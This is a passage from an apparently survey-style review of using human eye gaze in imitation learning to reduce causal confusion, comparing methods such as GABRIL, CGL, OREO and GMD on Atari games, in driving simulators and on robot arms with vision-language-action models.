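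Bera and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that had to find a truck in a forest and fly to within five metres of it. They trained on 180 flights by a human pilot and tested on 20 new pairs of starting points. Predicting gaze raised the completion rate from 16.8% to 30.5%, averaged over six training runs, and shortened the successful routes. With either policy, the drone hit something in about half of its flights. A later version, *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction*, introduces the name GRIL and reports that the method outperformed several other gaze methods on the drone task.

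*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* describes OREO, a two-stage method that needs no human signal beyond the recorded play. First, a network learns to compress each image into a grid of codes, drawn from a list of 512, and to rebuild the image from them. Things that look alike, such as the two paddles in *Pong*, tend to get the same code. Then, during policy training, OREO selects each code with probability one half and blanks out every position that has a selected code.

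This removes whole objects at a time. A cue covering four positions with the same code disappears completely half the time, whereas GMD's independent dropping removed all four only 24% of the time in the earlier example. But OREO drops codes regardless of what they represent, so it hides a digit as often as a ball. It keeps the policy from relying on any one object but doesn't indicate which objects the policy should attend to. In Park and colleagues' own test on 27 confounded games, OREO raised the average score from 73.2% of the human reference to 105.6%.

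### The comparison

The players chose a comfortable speed between 10 and 20 frames a second and recorded 1,160 minutes of play, about 77 minutes per game. Banayeeanzade and colleagues made new recordings because plain cloning had done badly on Atari-HEAD in their preliminary experiments. They suspected that the dataset's players were not good enough, which is hard to reconcile with the records those players matched or beat.

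For every method, game and setting, GABRIL trained eight models from different random starting points and ran each with 100 evaluation seeds, so each score is based on 800 evaluations, compared with 30 episodes in the CGL study. GABRIL also tuned the hyperparameters of all the methods, including the learning rate and the number of frames the policy receives.

The next table gives each method's average gain over cloning. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows the average drop in each method's own score across the 15 games when the icon appears.

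| Method | Mean gain, normal | Mean gain, confounded | Median gain, confounded | Mean fall caused by the icon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | – | – | – | 29.6% |
| CGL | 1.4% | 0.8% | −1.3% | 30.4% |
| AGIL | 3.5% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 26.3% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 31.0% |
| GRIL | 5.2% | 12.8% | 8.6% | 25.1% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% | 15.8% | 24.6% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 21.5% | 21.6% |
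| OREO with GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% | 25.4% | 24.2% |
| GMD with GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% | 27.0% | 22.5% |

GABRIL had the highest average of the single methods in the confounded games. Even without *Demon Attack*, its best game, its mean gain was about 24%. It beat cloning in 14 of the 15 confounded games, although the difference in *Up'n Down* was under four points in 4,270. Adding the gaze map to the image as an extra input channel, as the method ViSaRL does, did slightly worse than cloning, at −1.4%.

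OREO is the most useful comparison for judging what the human signal contributes. In the normal games, OREO matches GABRIL's 13.0% gain without using an eye tracker. With the icon on the screen, GABRIL's gain is more than twice OREO's, and OREO's scores fall slightly more than cloning's do. So in these games, hiding random objects improved play in general but gave no extra protection against the icon, while gaze gave some.

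Combining GABRIL with GMD produces the highest scores, but the icon lowers them by about as much as it lowers GABRIL's. Compared with GABRIL alone, the combination seems to improve play overall without reducing causal confusion. It also needs a gaze map during play, which GABRIL does not.

The paper's abstract gives a much larger number, an improvement "around 179% more" than that of other baselines. This percentage compares improvements rather than scores. For example, if one method beats cloning by 9.7% and another by 27.1%, the second improvement is 179% larger than the first, but the second score is only 16% higher. The published averages do not show which baseline the figure refers to. In the confounded games, GABRIL's mean gain is 51% larger than GMD's and 112% larger than GRIL's, and in the normal games it is no larger than OREO's.

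### How much of the damage gaze undoes

Gains over cloning do not show how much of the harm done by the icon a method repairs. One way to measure that is to divide the points a method wins back by the points cloning lost:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{method, confounded} - \text{cloning, confounded}}{\text{cloning, normal} - \text{cloning, confounded}}$$

| Game | Cloning, normal | Cloning, confounded | GABRIL, normal | GABRIL, confounded | Share recovered |
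|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qbert* | 8,645.8 | 3,597.1 | 9,305.9 | 5,839.8 | 44% |
| *Seaquest* | 506.3 | 405.8 | 674.9 | 567.7 | 161% |
| *Demon Attack* | 733.9 | 263.2 | 1,122.7 | 436.7 | 37% |
| *Road Runner* | 13,118.4 | 9,177.3 | 12,759.2 | 9,165.7 | 0% |

In *Qbert*, the icon lowers cloning's score by 5,049 points, and GABRIL recovers 2,243 of them, or 44%. The median share recovered over all 15 games is also 44%.

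In *Seaquest*, the measure overstates how well GABRIL resists the icon. GABRIL recovers more than all the points cloning lost, but most of this apparent recovery is better play in general. It already outscored cloning without the icon, and adding the icon lowered its score by 107 points, slightly more than the 101 cloning lost. In *Road Runner*, GABRIL recovers nothing, although GMD scores 15,600 with the icon and 13,598 without it. A misleading cue should not improve play, so the 2,000-point rise probably reflects variation between sets of trained models more than an effect of the icon.

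Comparing each method with its own normal score avoids the *Seaquest* problem. On average, the icon lowers cloning's score by 29.6% and GABRIL's by 21.6%, so by this measure gaze prevents about a quarter of the loss. GABRIL's score falls by less than cloning's in 13 of 15 games, but it still falls by 61% in *Demon Attack*.

### Why CGL's gain disappeared

In the original confounded test by Saran and colleagues, CGL outscored cloning by a mean of 571%, compared with 0.8% in the retest. Averaging and the choice of games account for part of the gap, since *H.E.R.O.*, the source of most of the 571%, is not among the retest's 15 games. On the ten games that appear in both tests with a cloning score above zero, the mean gain was 136% and the median 63% in the original test. In the retest, the mean was −2.6% and the median −3.6%. Even the retest's overall 0.8% depends on *Qbert*, where CGL gained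 38%. Without that game, the average is −1.8%. The two tests therefore still disagree, and nobody has established why. The explanations below are conjecture based on established facts.

Cloning was much stronger in the retest, which leaves less for gaze to improve. On confounded frames, it scored 1,002 in *Alien* and 291 in *Enduro*, up from 73 and 3.3 in the original test. The new recordings are also about five times as long as the 15 minutes per game that Saran and colleagues used. More data cannot be the whole explanation, because they also found a median gain of 57% in normal games with 300 minutes of play.

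The gaze maps also differed. Saran and colleagues used maps from a prediction network, which smooths out variation between individual glances, while the GABRIL study built its maps from recorded gaze. Noisy or broad maps may hurt CGL more than GABRIL.

Tuning could matter more than either. Saran and colleagues tried seven values for the weight of the gaze loss, a setting that plain cloning does not have. If the loss had no effect and they kept the best of the seven scores in each game, CGL would still have come out ahead in 17 or 18 of 20 games by chance, because the best of seven equally good attempts beats a single attempt seven times out of eight. It actually came out ahead in 19 normal games and 16 confounded ones. They mention only a grid search, so they may have chosen the weight in some sounder way, and chance could explain gains as large as theirs only if scores varied a lot between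 training runs. In the retest, the researchers had less incentive to tune CGL well, because it was competing with their own method.

OREO's gain shrank too, which suggests that something in the new set-up generally reduces gains. On the 14 confounded games in both tests, OREO beat cloning by an average of 21.8% in Park and colleagues' experiments and 10.5% in the retest. But CGL lost its whole advantage, while OREO kept about half. Training eight CGL models per game on the original Atari-HEAD recordings, with the weight fixed in advance, would show whether the recordings or the tuning caused CGL's loss.

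### Using a fifth of the gaze data

Eye tracking adds to the cost of recording, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested GABRIL with less gaze data. They trained on all the recorded actions in *Seaquest* and *Demon Attack* but applied the gaze loss to only a fraction of the frames. They report that the policies still performed reasonably well with 20% of the gaze data, which is about 15 minutes of eye tracking at the average of 77 minutes per game. This suggests that someone with a large collection of recordings without gaze data could add a short eye-tracked session instead of starting again.

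This evidence is limited, however, because it comes from the two games in which GABRIL improved most over cloning in normal play, by 53% and 33%. The results may not hold in games where gaze helps less. The published graphs also divide the standard deviations by five, which makes the results look less variable than they are.

### The copycat problem

Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that GABRIL is not designed to address the copycat problem, a form of causal confusion in which a policy works out the previous action from earlier observations and repeats it. Wen and colleagues, who named the problem in 2020, proposed that it arises when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the observations reveal the last action. As a check, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six of their simulated robot tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier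 to predict than the demonstrator's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the demonstrator and 0.0011 for the clone.

They also point out that de Haan and colleagues' experiments are copycat tests, since the added cue is the previous action itself. Gaze can help there because the cue is an icon in its own part of the screen, which players ignore. When a policy receives several frames at once, it can also infer the previous action from the objects players are watching. If the paddle in *Breakout* is further left than it was one frame earlier, the last action was "left". A gaze map correctly marks the paddle as important, but it doesn't separate the paddle's position, which the network should use, from its movement, which the network should ignore. Hiding all movement would not work either, because the policy needs successive frames to see which way the ball is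 going.

In any case, gaze is correlated with the previous action. Bera and colleagues observed that their drone pilot looked towards one side of the image before turning that way. During the turn, a gaze map that includes earlier frames still contains that glance, so it reveals something about the action already under way.

Remedies for the copycat problem target the actions instead. Wen and colleagues added a second network that tries to predict the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and trained the policy to make that prediction fail. The second network also receives the current action, so the policy loses only information about the previous action that the current action doesn't contain. Without this input, the policy would have to discard much of the information it needs, because the two actions are usually almost the same. The method raised the hopping robot's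 average reward from 293 to 1,086, compared with the demonstrator's 1,780, but did not significantly improve performance when the policy had to work from images.

A simpler remedy does work with images. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) trained a small network to predict each action from past actions alone, then gave extra weight to the frames that network got wrong, which are mostly moments when the demonstrator responds to something new. In the invented braking example, the brake-light rule fails on 20 frames and the pedestrian rule on 80 others, so the pedestrian rule becomes the better fit if each of the 20 gets more than four times the weight of each of the 80.

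They tested this in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. A policy that received only the current frame completed 42.7% of test drives, and one that also received earlier frames completed 33.0%. Reweighting raised the second figure to 43.4%, which only made up for the harm done by the earlier frames. But all three policies also received the car's speed, the main thing a driver would otherwise need earlier frames to judge. When the researchers withheld the speed, the current-frame policy completed 9.2% of drives, the policy with earlier frames completed 25.7%, and the reweighted policy completed 36.8%, so reweighting helped the policy benefit from the earlier frames. Too much extra weight made policies worse, and some could no longer stay in their lane.

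Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, changed the network's design instead and report better results than earlier methods in CARLA and in simulated robot tasks. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) lists other remedies for driving planners, such as hiding the car's past positions in half of the training examples or penalising a policy for retaining information about past actions. All of these methods need only the recordings, with no eye tracker, but someone must know in advance that past actions are the misleading cue. A gaze loss can work against a cue that nobody has identified, as long as the cue appears where the demonstrator does not look.

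## Drivers' gaze in simulated and real traffic

A driver's gaze is harder to record than an Atari player's, and harder to match to the policy's input. An Atari player looks at one flat screen, and the policy receives everything on it. Drivers turn their heads, check mirrors and look out of side windows, while the policy usually gets only what a few fixed cameras record.

### DR(eye)VE and BDD-A

In *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention*, Palazzi, Abati and colleagues (2017) recorded the DR(eye)VE dataset on real roads. Eight drivers wore eye-tracking glasses, and a camera on the car's roof filmed the road. Software matched visual details between the glasses' video and the roof video to locate each gaze point in the roof video. Each gaze map combines one second of gaze.

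In *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2017) built BDD-A (Berkeley DeepDrive Attention) from existing dashboard videos. They cut ten-second clips around moments of braking in busy areas and showed them to experienced drivers in a laboratory. The viewers imagined they were driving instructors and pressed a key whenever the driver needed a warning. Each gaze map combines the gaze of at least four viewers.

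| | DR(eye)VE | BDD-A |
|---|---|---|
| Whose gaze | 8 people driving | 45 people watching |
| Footage | 74 drives, 6 hours, 555,000 frames | 1,232 clips, 3.5 hours |
| Gaze samples per second | 60 | 1,000 |
| Braking events | 464 | 1,427 |
| Cars per frame | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Pedestrians per frame | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Most of DR(eye)VE shows people driving straight ahead and looking at the vanishing point, where the edges of the road seem to meet. Gaze strayed far from the drive's average in only about 20% of frames. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2023), in *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze Allocation*, labelled the drivers' actions and found turns and lane changes in less than 7% of frames. When drivers looked out of a side window, their gaze often fell outside the roof camera's view, and the original processing either put it in the wrong place in the image or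 left the gaze map blank. This happened in nearly all safety-critical situations, such as crossing an intersection. The videos from the glasses and the roof camera were also out of sync, typically by about seven frames.

Xia and colleagues used gaze to find the rare frames that matter. They measured how much each frame's gaze map differed from the average map of its clip, and trained their gaze-prediction network more often on the frames that differed most. Keyframe reweighting, described above, similarly emphasizes important frames when training policies, but uses actions to identify them.

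Neither dataset is well suited to behavioural cloning. DR(eye)VE has no steering-wheel data, so *Gaze-Informed Vision Transformers* (2023) inferred turns from the car's position and speed and checked them visually. BDD-A gives speed and heading only once a second, and its gaze data comes from people who were not driving.

### When the person looking is not the person driving

An observer's gaze shows what the observer found important in the scene, which may not be what the driver was responding to. Mars and Navarro (2012), in *Where We Look When We Drive*, measured the difference by putting the same 17 people in both roles. The participants drove four laps of a winding road in a simulator. For another four laps, the car steered itself while they kept their hands on the wheel and stayed ready to avoid obstacles.

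In a bend, drivers look mostly near the tangent point, where the inside edge of the road seems to reverse direction. Drivers spent 72.2% of the time looking at the area around it when they steered and 67.5% when the car did. When the car steered, they looked further into the bend more often. *Looking at the Road When Driving Around Bends* reports a larger difference on the approach to a bend, where far-ahead gaze made up 17.7% of the total when the car steered and 8.4% when the driver did.

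These participants still sat at a steering wheel and expected to use it. People who watch a video have less reason to look where a driver would, and they see less of the scene. *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2024) compared DR(eye)VE with MAAD, in which people watched the same drives on a monitor. The gaze patterns were similar when the driver had right of way. When the driver had to yield, the driver looked towards the side windows and mirrors, but the viewers could not see past the edge of the picture and looked nearer the centre. At one junction, the driver repeatedly checked the intersecting road while the viewers watched the middle of the frame or passing cars. Training a policy on the viewers' gaze would direct its attention away from the intersecting road, which was the driver's reason for waiting.

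Observers' gaze also has advantages. A driver can look at only one thing at a time, while several viewers' combined gaze can mark two pedestrians at once, and averaging removes much of the gaze that lands on trees and buildings. Xia and colleagues made laboratory gaze maps for 200 clips from DR(eye)VE and asked 32 people whether the laboratory map or the real driver's map looked more like the gaze of a good driver. Participants chose the laboratory map in 71% of 736 trials.

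However, that question is about where a driver should look, and resolving causal confusion requires knowing what the recorded driver responded to. If a driver brakes late because they failed to notice a cyclist, the viewers' gaze marks the cyclist in frames where the driver was not yet responding to it. The driver's own gaze has the opposite problem, because it shows where the driver looked even if safe driving required looking somewhere else (*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, 2025).

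### Blurring what the driver did not look at

*Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents via Gaze Supervision* (Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues, 2022) avoided the mismatch by recording gaze and driving from the same people in a simulator. The goal was to repair an existing policy, Learning by Cheating (LBC). In LBC, a teacher network first learns to drive from a perfect overhead map. It then trains a student network that receives three camera images and a marker for the next waypoint.

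At traffic lights, the student sometimes stayed put after the light turned green and sometimes set off on red when the opposing traffic moved. To see what its output depended on, Biswas and colleagues used the kind of blurring test that Saran and colleagues had used on Atari agents. In a scene where the car stopped and never restarted, the image patch at the base of the traffic light influenced the output most.

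Seven licensed drivers recorded demonstrations in DReyeVR, a version of the CARLA driving simulator for virtual-reality headsets with built-in eye tracking. They could turn their heads to look around, as in a real car. Three got motion sickness and could not finish, and some recordings were faulty. That left 17 routes of about four minutes each, or roughly 70 minutes in total.

The method, described in full in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents* (2024), has four steps:

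1. Software separates fixations from saccades and discards the saccades.
2. Gaussian bumps at the fixations from the last 15 seconds form a gaze map for each frame.
3. The map is used to make two altered copies of the frame. In x_keep, everything outside the gazed regions is blurred. In x_blur, the gazed regions themselves are blurred.
4. The network processes the original frame x and both copies, and a triplet loss compares the resulting internal representations, written φ:

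$$\mathcal{L}_{T} = \max\big(\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_{keep})\| - \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_{blur})\| + m,\ 0\big)$$

The loss is zero once x_blur is further from the original than x_keep is, by at least the margin m. Some invented distances, with m = 1, show how it behaves:

| What the representation depends on | Distance to x_keep | Distance to x_blur | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly what the driver looked at | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
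| mostly a cue elsewhere | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| both, strongly | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The triplet loss measures how much the representation changes when detail disappears, whereas CGL and GABRIL act on the network's activity. The triplet loss therefore comes closer to measuring what the policy depends on. It also works for networks without convolutional layers.

The last row of the table shows that a policy can depend heavily on a misleading cue and still have zero loss, provided it depends even more on what the driver looked at. The loss therefore does not ensure that the policy is independent of things the driver did not look at, contrary to what Biswas and colleagues argue. Blurring also removes fine detail more thoroughly than colour, so a lit brake light may remain visible as a red smudge. Biswas and colleagues themselves suggest that deleting objects would be more direct. The 15-second window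 is also long enough for a car at 30 km/h to cover 125 metres, so the map can include things that no longer matter.

### What the gaze loss changed

Seventy minutes of driving is too little to train this policy from scratch, so Biswas and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained student. In the mixed version, they combined the human recordings with about 600 minutes of driving by a rule-based autopilot, which has no gaze to record. The total loss was the usual driving loss plus 0.1 times the triplet loss, which applied only to the human recordings.

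They tested on Longest6, a set of 36 routes in six simulated towns. The driving score multiplies the percentage of a route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction, so the maximum is 100. They also measured how much the regions that influenced the policy overlapped with the regions people looked at, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover together.

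| Training | Driving score | Overlap with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human recordings, gaze loss only | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human recordings, driving and gaze losses | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Mixed recordings, driving loss only | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Mixed recordings, driving and gaze losses | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Autopilot recordings with synthetic gaze, both losses | 10.76 | 0.13 |

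The fairest comparison is between the two mixed versions, because they use the same recordings. Adding the gaze loss raised the driving score by 1.8 points, or 23%, and the overlap from 0.12 to 0.18. But both driving scores are very low on a scale of 100, and the table doesn't report the spread across training runs. The overall score also doesn't show whether the car restarted at green lights more often.

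More overlap with human gaze did not reliably mean better driving. Training on the gaze loss alone gave the most overlap and by far the worst driving, perhaps because the network forgot much of its earlier training. The small human dataset also seems to have been part of the problem. In the 2022 results, on a different set of 26 routes, fine-tuning on it lowered the pretrained policy's score from 16.4 to 5.41 with the gaze loss alone, and to 4.93 with the driving loss alone.

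The best score came from synthetic gaze, generated by a program with access to the simulator's scene data. The program picked an object, stayed on it for a while and then switched, usually to whatever ranked highest on a fixed list: the vehicle in front, a pedestrian, a stop sign, a traffic light, the vanishing point, an oncoming vehicle. Biswas and colleagues attribute the result to a cleaner signal. But this version also imitated the autopilot's driving instead of people's, and there is no version trained on the autopilot's driving without the gaze loss, so the driving data could explain the difference.

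A short list of object types may be able to replace much of what gaze contributes in a simulator. *Guiding Attention in End to End Driving Models* (2025) uses no gaze data. It trains a policy's attention towards masks of chosen object classes within a set distance, and reports the same driving ability with about a quarter of the training data.

### GABRIL's driving test

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested their gaze loss in CARLA as well as in Atari games. From the 44 tasks in Bench2Drive, a driving benchmark, they chose the ten they considered most likely to produce causal confusion and recorded 20 demonstrations of each. The 200 drives total 71 minutes, about 21 seconds each. The drivers used an ordinary monitor with an eye tracker mounted below it. The researchers kept only drives without collisions.

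They tested each policy on the recorded routes with a new random seed, and on unseen routes with other combinations of weather and lighting. Scores are again out of 100.

| Method | Seen routes | Unseen routes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 49.68 | 17.03 |
| CGL | 37.06 | 11.60 |
| GMD | 46.40 | 14.23 |
| Gaze map as an extra input channel | 48.83 | 13.40 |
| GRIL | 49.59 | 25.27 |
| AGIL | 52.74 | 25.44 |
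| Contrastive method of Biswas and colleagues | 54.35 | 18.03 |
| GABRIL with GMD | 56.54 | 18.92 |
| GABRIL | 57.90 | 25.55 |

The paper reports that GABRIL improves on cloning by 8.2% on seen routes and 8.5% on unseen ones. These are differences in points (57.90 − 49.68 = 8.22 and 25.55 − 17.03 = 8.52), and the relative gains are 17% and 50%. The abstract's claim of 76% more improvement than the next best method matches the seen routes, where GABRIL gained 8.22 points and the contrastive method 4.67. On unseen routes, GABRIL leads AGIL by only 0.11 points.

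Each method's scores come from one trained model, compared with eight per game in the Atari test, so a lucky or unlucky training run could change the ranking. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues reran most of these methods on the same recordings in *AutoFocus-IL* to compare them with model-made maps. GABRIL's gains over cloning were similar, at 7.4 and 7.7 points, but GABRIL with GMD scored 42.3 on seen routes instead of 56.5. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but a 14-point change makes small differences in the table hard to trust.

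The main test also had no version with an added misleading cue, so it can't show whether GABRIL reduced causal confusion or improved driving in general. The direct evidence for reduced confusion is a handful of examples. In one from Banayeeanzade and colleagues, a car is about to turn left at an intersection. The cloned policy's activity concentrates on traffic lights to the side, while GABRIL's concentrates on the oncoming cars and the light ahead.

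### Seeing without looking, and looking without needing to

Peripheral vision matters in driving as it does in *Breakout*. Mars and Navarro distinguish between looking ahead to anticipate the road and making small corrections to lane position, which probably rely on peripheral vision. Palazzi and colleagues noticed that drivers often do not look at road signs, oncoming cars or pedestrians on the pavement. They explain that many of these objects first appear near the vanishing point, where the driver is already looking, and stay visible in peripheral vision as they approach.

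As in the Atari games, a gaze loss discourages the policy from using things drivers see only in their peripheral vision. If a driver stays in lane using markings at the edge of their vision, the contrastive method blurs those markings in x_keep and trains the network to change its representation as little as possible in response. The driving loss has the opposite effect, because a policy that ignores the markings will predict steering badly. This conflict may be another reason the gaze loss did so poorly by itself. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for things drivers monitor only with peripheral vision, though they consider this less likely than a mix of direct and peripheral looking. Wider gaze maps would include more of what the driver sees, but also more misleading cues.

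Drivers also look at things that do not affect their next action. For example, Palazzi and colleagues' annotators found glances at advertisements. Other glances only become useful later, as a driver may look past the current bend to see whether another one follows. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that nearly 3% of fixations in DR(eye)VE landed on the speedometer, mirrors or passengers. A glance at the speedometer complicates the brake-light example, because the light can fall inside the gazed region even if the driver pays no attention to it. But discarding every glance inside the car would lose information, since drivers check their mirrors before changing lanes.

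*FocusDrive* (2026) trains a model to predict recorded driver gaze, but for planning it uses annotations of what matters in the scene instead of raw gaze. Automatic screening selects the annotations, and people then review them. This process can remove idle glances and add things a driver saw only peripherally, but the review takes extra human work.

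## GazeAct and Gaze Prompts: operators' gaze for training robot arms

People often demonstrate tasks to robot arms by teleoperation, or controlling the robot remotely. In many set-ups, the operator watches the same camera images that the policy will receive, which makes gaze easier to use than in driving.

Heecheol Kim, Yoshiyuki Ohmura and Yasuo Kuniyoshi introduced human gaze to imitation learning for robot arms in 2020, to keep irrelevant objects from distracting the policy. Their 2022 paper, *Memory-based gaze prediction in deep imitation learning for robot manipulation*, describes the method. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the images from the robot's stereo camera, and an eye tracker in the headset records which point of the image the operator is looking at. A network learns to predict that point. When the robot works by itself, the policy receives a 64-by-64-pixel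 crop of a 256-by-256 image around the predicted point, along with the gaze coordinates and the arm's position.

People may look at different places in similar situations, so the network predicts a mixture of eight Gaussians and uses the most likely point. This avoids a problem with GRIL's squared error, which pulls predictions towards a point halfway between two likely gaze targets.

The crop leaves out fifteen sixteenths of the image, so it blocks misleading cues more thoroughly than AGIL, which also passes on the unmodified frame. But the gaze predictor still receives the whole image and can learn the wrong cue. In one task, the robot had to move a green toy apple to another plate and then put a red apple on the plate the green one had left. A predictor given only the current image could not identify that plate. In one recording, its predicted gaze reached the right plate only once the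 operator was already moving the arm there. The arm's movement is useless as a cue when the robot works by itself, because the arm then follows the predicted gaze. With this predictor, the robot completed 33.3% of 21 trials, compared with 66.7% for one that also used earlier images.

The same three researchers later used the method to thread a needle in *Gaze-based dual resolution deep imitation learning for high-precision dexterous robot manipulation* (2021). They then scaled it up in *Multi-task real-robot data with gaze attention for dual-arm fine manipulation* (2024), whose dataset has 224,000 episodes with gaze, but each covers a single step, such as grasping a nut, and lasts 2.4 seconds on average. According to *Enhancing Reusability of Learned Skills for Robot Manipulation via Gaze and Bottleneck* (2025), one drawback of crops is that they are sensitive to the visual changes that occur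 when an object moves to a new position.

Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Look, Focus, Act*, kept the parts of the image away from the gaze but showed them in less detail. Their policy divides the image into 20 patches, which are small near the predicted gaze and larger further out, instead of 324 small ones. They report that this made the policy more robust to background distractors. To handle delays in the video link, they numbered each camera image and had the headset send the number back with the gaze, so that they could match each gaze point to the image the operator was looking at.

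### Operators also watch the gripper

Teleoperation can change where people look. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025) asked eight people to pick up a fork or spoon and put it in a cup or on a knife rest. They used their bare hands, a hand-held robot gripper, a robot arm that they moved directly, and teleoperation, in which a second arm copied the first. The participants watched the second arm from a distance, not through a camera.

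During teleoperation, operators' gaze shifted from the fork, spoon and cup towards the gripper. People know where their own hand is without looking, but they have to watch a remote gripper. The shift matters for training a policy because the robot already measures its gripper's position, so attending to the gripper adds little.

Ishida and colleagues then trained policies to put the fork in the cup. All the policies learned from the same teleoperated demonstrations, and only the source of the gaze differed. For each source, a network learned to predict gaze. The training images stayed clear around the predicted point, and a fractal pattern covered them more heavily further away. The table gives the success rates in percent, from 16 trials each.

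| Source of gaze | Pick | Place | Pick, with distractors | Place, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 43.8 | 93.8 | 18.8 | 37.5 |
| Bare hands | 75.0 | 100.0 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Hand-held gripper | 75.0 | 31.3 | 75.0 | 18.8 |
| Arm moved directly | 37.5 | 62.5 | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| Teleoperation | 0.0 | 18.8 | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Gaze from bare-handed demonstrations helped most when there were distractors on the table. It raised the success rate for picking by 31 points in the ordinary scene and by 50 with distractors, which is consistent with gaze teaching the policy to ignore irrelevant objects. For placing, the gains were 6 and 44 points, but the policy without gaze already succeeded almost 100% of the time in the ordinary scene, so there was little room for improvement. However, sixteen trials of one task is a small sample, and covering the background with random patterns may help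 against distractors regardless of which area is left clear.

With gaze from teleoperation, the policy never picked up the fork. If the predicted gaze rests on the gripper, the fractal pattern can cover the fork, and the policy learns to act without the fork in view. Ishida and colleagues also suggest that gaze divided among several things is harder to predict. Asking people to look at the object and then at its destination shifted their gaze toward those targets with every device. This remedy is easy to apply, but gaze that follows an instruction is weaker evidence of what the person would have responded to without the instruction.

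### A gaze loss for vision-language-action models

Recent work applies gaze to VLAs. These models cut each camera image into patches and use attention to decide how much each patch contributes. Attention gives every patch j a share S_j, and the shares sum to one. In Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, the shares come from comparing a summary of the written instruction, q, with a description k_j of each patch, where d is the length of these vectors:

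$$S_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Their gaze loss is the KL divergence between the gaze map G, averaged over the same patches, and these shares. A weight λ sets its strength relative to the usual loss for predicting actions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{action} + \lambda \sum_j G_j \log\frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

The policy needs no gaze data when it runs. The loss formula is almost the same as CGL's, so it too discourages attention away from the operator's gaze only indirectly. The loss applies only to attention from the instruction in the last layer of the vision-language network, but the part of π0 that produces actions can attend to every image patch by itself. A policy could therefore have a low loss and still act on a cue the operator never looked at.

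Pani and Yang had no recorded gaze for their robot data, so they generated gaze maps with GLC, a network that predicts where people look in first-person video. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, π0's average success rate rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. Its attention also moved towards the predicted gaze. The ten image patches that received the most attention covered 51% of the gaze map, up from 19%.

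On the ten LIBERO tasks that test spatial instructions, the average success rate rose from 85.9% to 95.5%, but most of the increase came from two tasks. Picking up a bowl next to a plate rose from 50% to 100%, and picking one up from a wooden cabinet from 70.3% to 100%. Two other tasks got worse. Pani and Yang also gave the policy images that were sharp only around the predicted gaze, and the average fell to 78.5%, perhaps because the policy needed the surroundings.

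### GazeAct: recorded gaze across several cameras

In October 2026, the same group replaced the synthetic maps with operators' gaze in *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). For the GazeAct dataset, 20 people each demonstrated 40 tasks 15 times, for a total of 12,000 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each. The tasks come from homes, kitchens, hospitals, laboratories and sports. Operators watched a screen while an eye tracker sampled their gaze 300 times a second. They could switch between views from a camera above the table and one on each of the robot's wrists.

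The policy receives all three views at once, but the operator sees only one at a time. To estimate the gaze point in the other two, the software uses depth to find the point in space the operator was looking at and calculates where it appears in those images. It then corrects the result by matching visual details between the views. On 300 frames that a person had checked, the average error was 1.36 patches, compared with 2.57 without this correction.

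The transfer fails if something blocks the view or the point lies outside the other camera's image. Across five tasks, it worked for 79.4% of the left wrist camera's targets and 71.0% of the right's. Otherwise, the software substitutes a map that peaks at the centre of the image. Such maps are generally poor targets, as the comparison of gaze sources below shows, so a better transfer method might increase the benefit. Pani and colleagues kept the original gaze and all the camera images, so this step can be redone without new recordings.

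They trained π0.5, a successor to π0, with and without the gaze loss and ran each version 100 times on 18 real tasks. Average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. Every task improved, with gains ranging from three points for hitting a nail with a hammer to 25 points for putting a cup on a plate. With the gaze loss, the success rate of OpenVLA, a different VLA, also rose from 45.2% to 55.7% on six of the tasks.

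### Whose gaze, and how strong a loss

A gaze loss could help just by making attention less erratic, regardless of where it points. To test this, both studies replaced the gaze map with other targets. The table gives success rates in percent for the ten simulated spatial tasks and for six of GazeAct's real tasks.

| Target for attention | Simulation, synthetic gaze study | Real robot, GazeAct |
|---|---|---|
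| None | 85.9 | 59.5 |
| Operators' recorded gaze | – | 73.5 |
| Gaze predicted by GLC | 95.5 | 67.2 |
| GLC after further training on recorded gaze | 94.8 | – |
| DeepGaze, which predicts gaze from single images | 86.3 | – |
| Centre of the image | – | 55.5 |
| All patches equally | 57.1 | 49.5 |

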